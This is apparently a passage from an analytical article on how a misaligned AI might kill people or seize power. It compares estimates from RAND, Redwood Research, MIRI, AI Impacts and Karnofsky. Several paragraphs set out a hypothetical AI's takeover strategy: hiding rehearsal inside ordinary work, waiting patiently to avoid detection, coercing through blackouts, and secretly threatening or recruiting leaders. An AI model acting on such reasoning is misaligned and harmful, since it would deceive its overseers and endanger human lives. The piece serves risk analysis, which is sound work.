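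People usually reply that the AI depends on humans only until machines can do their work. According to RAND, a single software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. AI Impacts answers that robots could have capable hands without having a chip engineer's skills. A careful AI would have to rehearse the whole process first, and people would notice if it were making chips or running its own grid.

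MIRI's argument undermines that answer. If people were already using AI to run grids and chip factories, the rehearsal would look like ordinary work. A reader of the AI Impacts article also complained that it overstates the obstacles by never seriously considering how an AI would try to solve them. Both objections seem fair, but they concern how long AI will depend on people, and today's AI is still far from being able to maintain a power station.

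So a patient AI would have good reason to protect infrastructure for now. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, compares it to a population preparing a revolution, whose members mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail and wait until they can win together. Years without an attack would then be weak evidence that the AI was harmless.

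### How many people might a takeover kill?

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the most explicit estimate. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. The author calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

The calculation starts with the 25 percent chance that everyone dies. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die:

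0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Deaths could have three main causes. AIs might expand industry so far that they made the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. They might kill people to win or keep power. Or they might want people dead, which the author considers much less likely. Keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a slight concern for humans could be enough to save most of them. One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even that much at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If the commenter is right, many more people would probably die.

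A weaker AI might kill more people during the takeover itself, because it would be less sure of winning without mass deaths. Redwood's example of a deadly method is a pandemic, and the notes don't mention power grids or transport as ways to kill. The estimate also counts extinction within 300 years as a result of the takeover, so it doesn't conflict with a toll of thousands in the first weeks.

Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team's 2025 RAND study of extinction risk covered only the death of every human, and that even the collapse of society would not have counted. An attack on infrastructure was therefore never a serious candidate, and its absence from the results is little guide to how many people it could kill.

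The RAND team judged pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though it was unsure how AI would help with the gases, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It also concluded that as people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". AI Impacts makes a similar argument.

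| Analysis | Most important ways to kill | Place of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Left open | A source of power that people hand over |
| AI Impacts | Left open | Keeps the AI alive |
| RAND, described by The Sociable | Pathogens, greenhouse gases | Gives the AI physical reach and keeps it alive |
| Redwood Research | Industrial expansion, the takeover itself | Not discussed as a weapon |

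All four focus more on what an AI could do with working infrastructure than on how many people it could kill by breaking it. This agrees with the evidence from blackouts but confirms it only weakly, since none of the four includes a calculation of a blackout's toll.

### Threats, distraction and war

An attack that killed few people could still help an AI gain power. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The bombing had killed about 0.013 percent of its population. A week-long blackout that killed between 5,000 and 20,000 of 100 million people would kill about the same share, 0.005 to 0.02 percent.

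The comparison makes coercion look too easy. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Ukraine has fought on through years of attacks on its power stations. An AI without soldiers would also have to convince people that it could keep repeating the attack and that it would stop if they obeyed. The threat would reveal the AI, and people might respond by disconnecting everything it could reach. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could threaten or recruit a few key people instead, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. That would require much less destruction and might stay secret.

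A blackout could also distract people from something more important. In the RAND exercises, officials took a week to identify the attacker, and during that time AI agents spread through computer systems worldwide and began to take control of factories. RAND wrote these events into the scenario, so they don't show that a real AI could do the same. A large blackout would also put every government on alert, which is a serious drawback for a distraction.

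War between states is probably the most dangerous indirect effect. The attack in the exercises killed 26 people in Los Angeles, fewer than die on American roads in an ordinary day. Players still said that if China were responsible, it would be an act of war, and the United States would need to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI were responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so wrongly blaming China could start a conflict with the country whose help they needed most. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

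The seven officials and experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described how a state that had secretly entered food or water systems could cause an outage by losing control of its own AI agent, and said the United States might not limit its response to cyberspace. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI that both carries out attacks and detects them, because leaders might trust its reports too readily and order a military response.

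There are reasons to doubt that this would end in war. No publicly known cyberattack has started a war between states, and governments usually take time to investigate. According to a RAND newsletter, an article by RAND researchers identifies six ways AI could cause a major war but concludes that it probably won't. The exercises also show only what a few dozen players discussed in a game of about two hours. But a nuclear war could kill many millions of people, so even a small chance that a blackout would trigger one could add more expected deaths than the blackout itself would cause.

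### Does a low toll make the whole risk small?

The upper limit on deaths through infrastructure covers only one way an AI could kill people, and other ways may be far deadlier. Redwood guesses that a takeover would kill half of humanity, or about four billion people. Even a one in 200,000 chance of that carries as many expected deaths as a blackout certain to kill 20,000 people. Nobody can measure such small chances reliably, but the comparison shows that the total expected deaths could be high even if blackouts would kill few people.

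Routes can also make each other worse. In a hypothetical pandemic that infected 50 million people, suppose losing power and hospital care raised the share who died from 1 to 2 percent. The blackout would then add 500,000 deaths, 25 times the upper estimate for a week without power alone. The RAND team made a related point, that a society already in collapse would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

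People who are less worried can reasonably argue that if an early attack through infrastructure killed thousands, nearly everyone would survive and have a strong reason to find the AI, disconnect it and inspect others like it. Regulators reacted quickly after the second 737 MAX crash, and so did CrowdStrike after its faulty update. Such an attack would be much less dangerous than a disaster that left people unable to learn from it.

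People may also have time to notice a misaligned AI's plans before it can carry them out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. An AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, and its failures along the way could reveal what it was trying to do.

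Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because a revolution can begin quickly once people see a chance to win. A capable AI might also understand that a failed attack would alert everyone, and so give no such warning. An impatient AI would be more likely to attack early, but Redwood's author thinks impatience makes a successful takeover less likely, partly because such an AI would have more reason to accept a deal with people. If so, the AIs most likely to attack the grid soon are also the ones people have the best chance of stopping, and an absence of attacks on the grid is weak evidence about the others.
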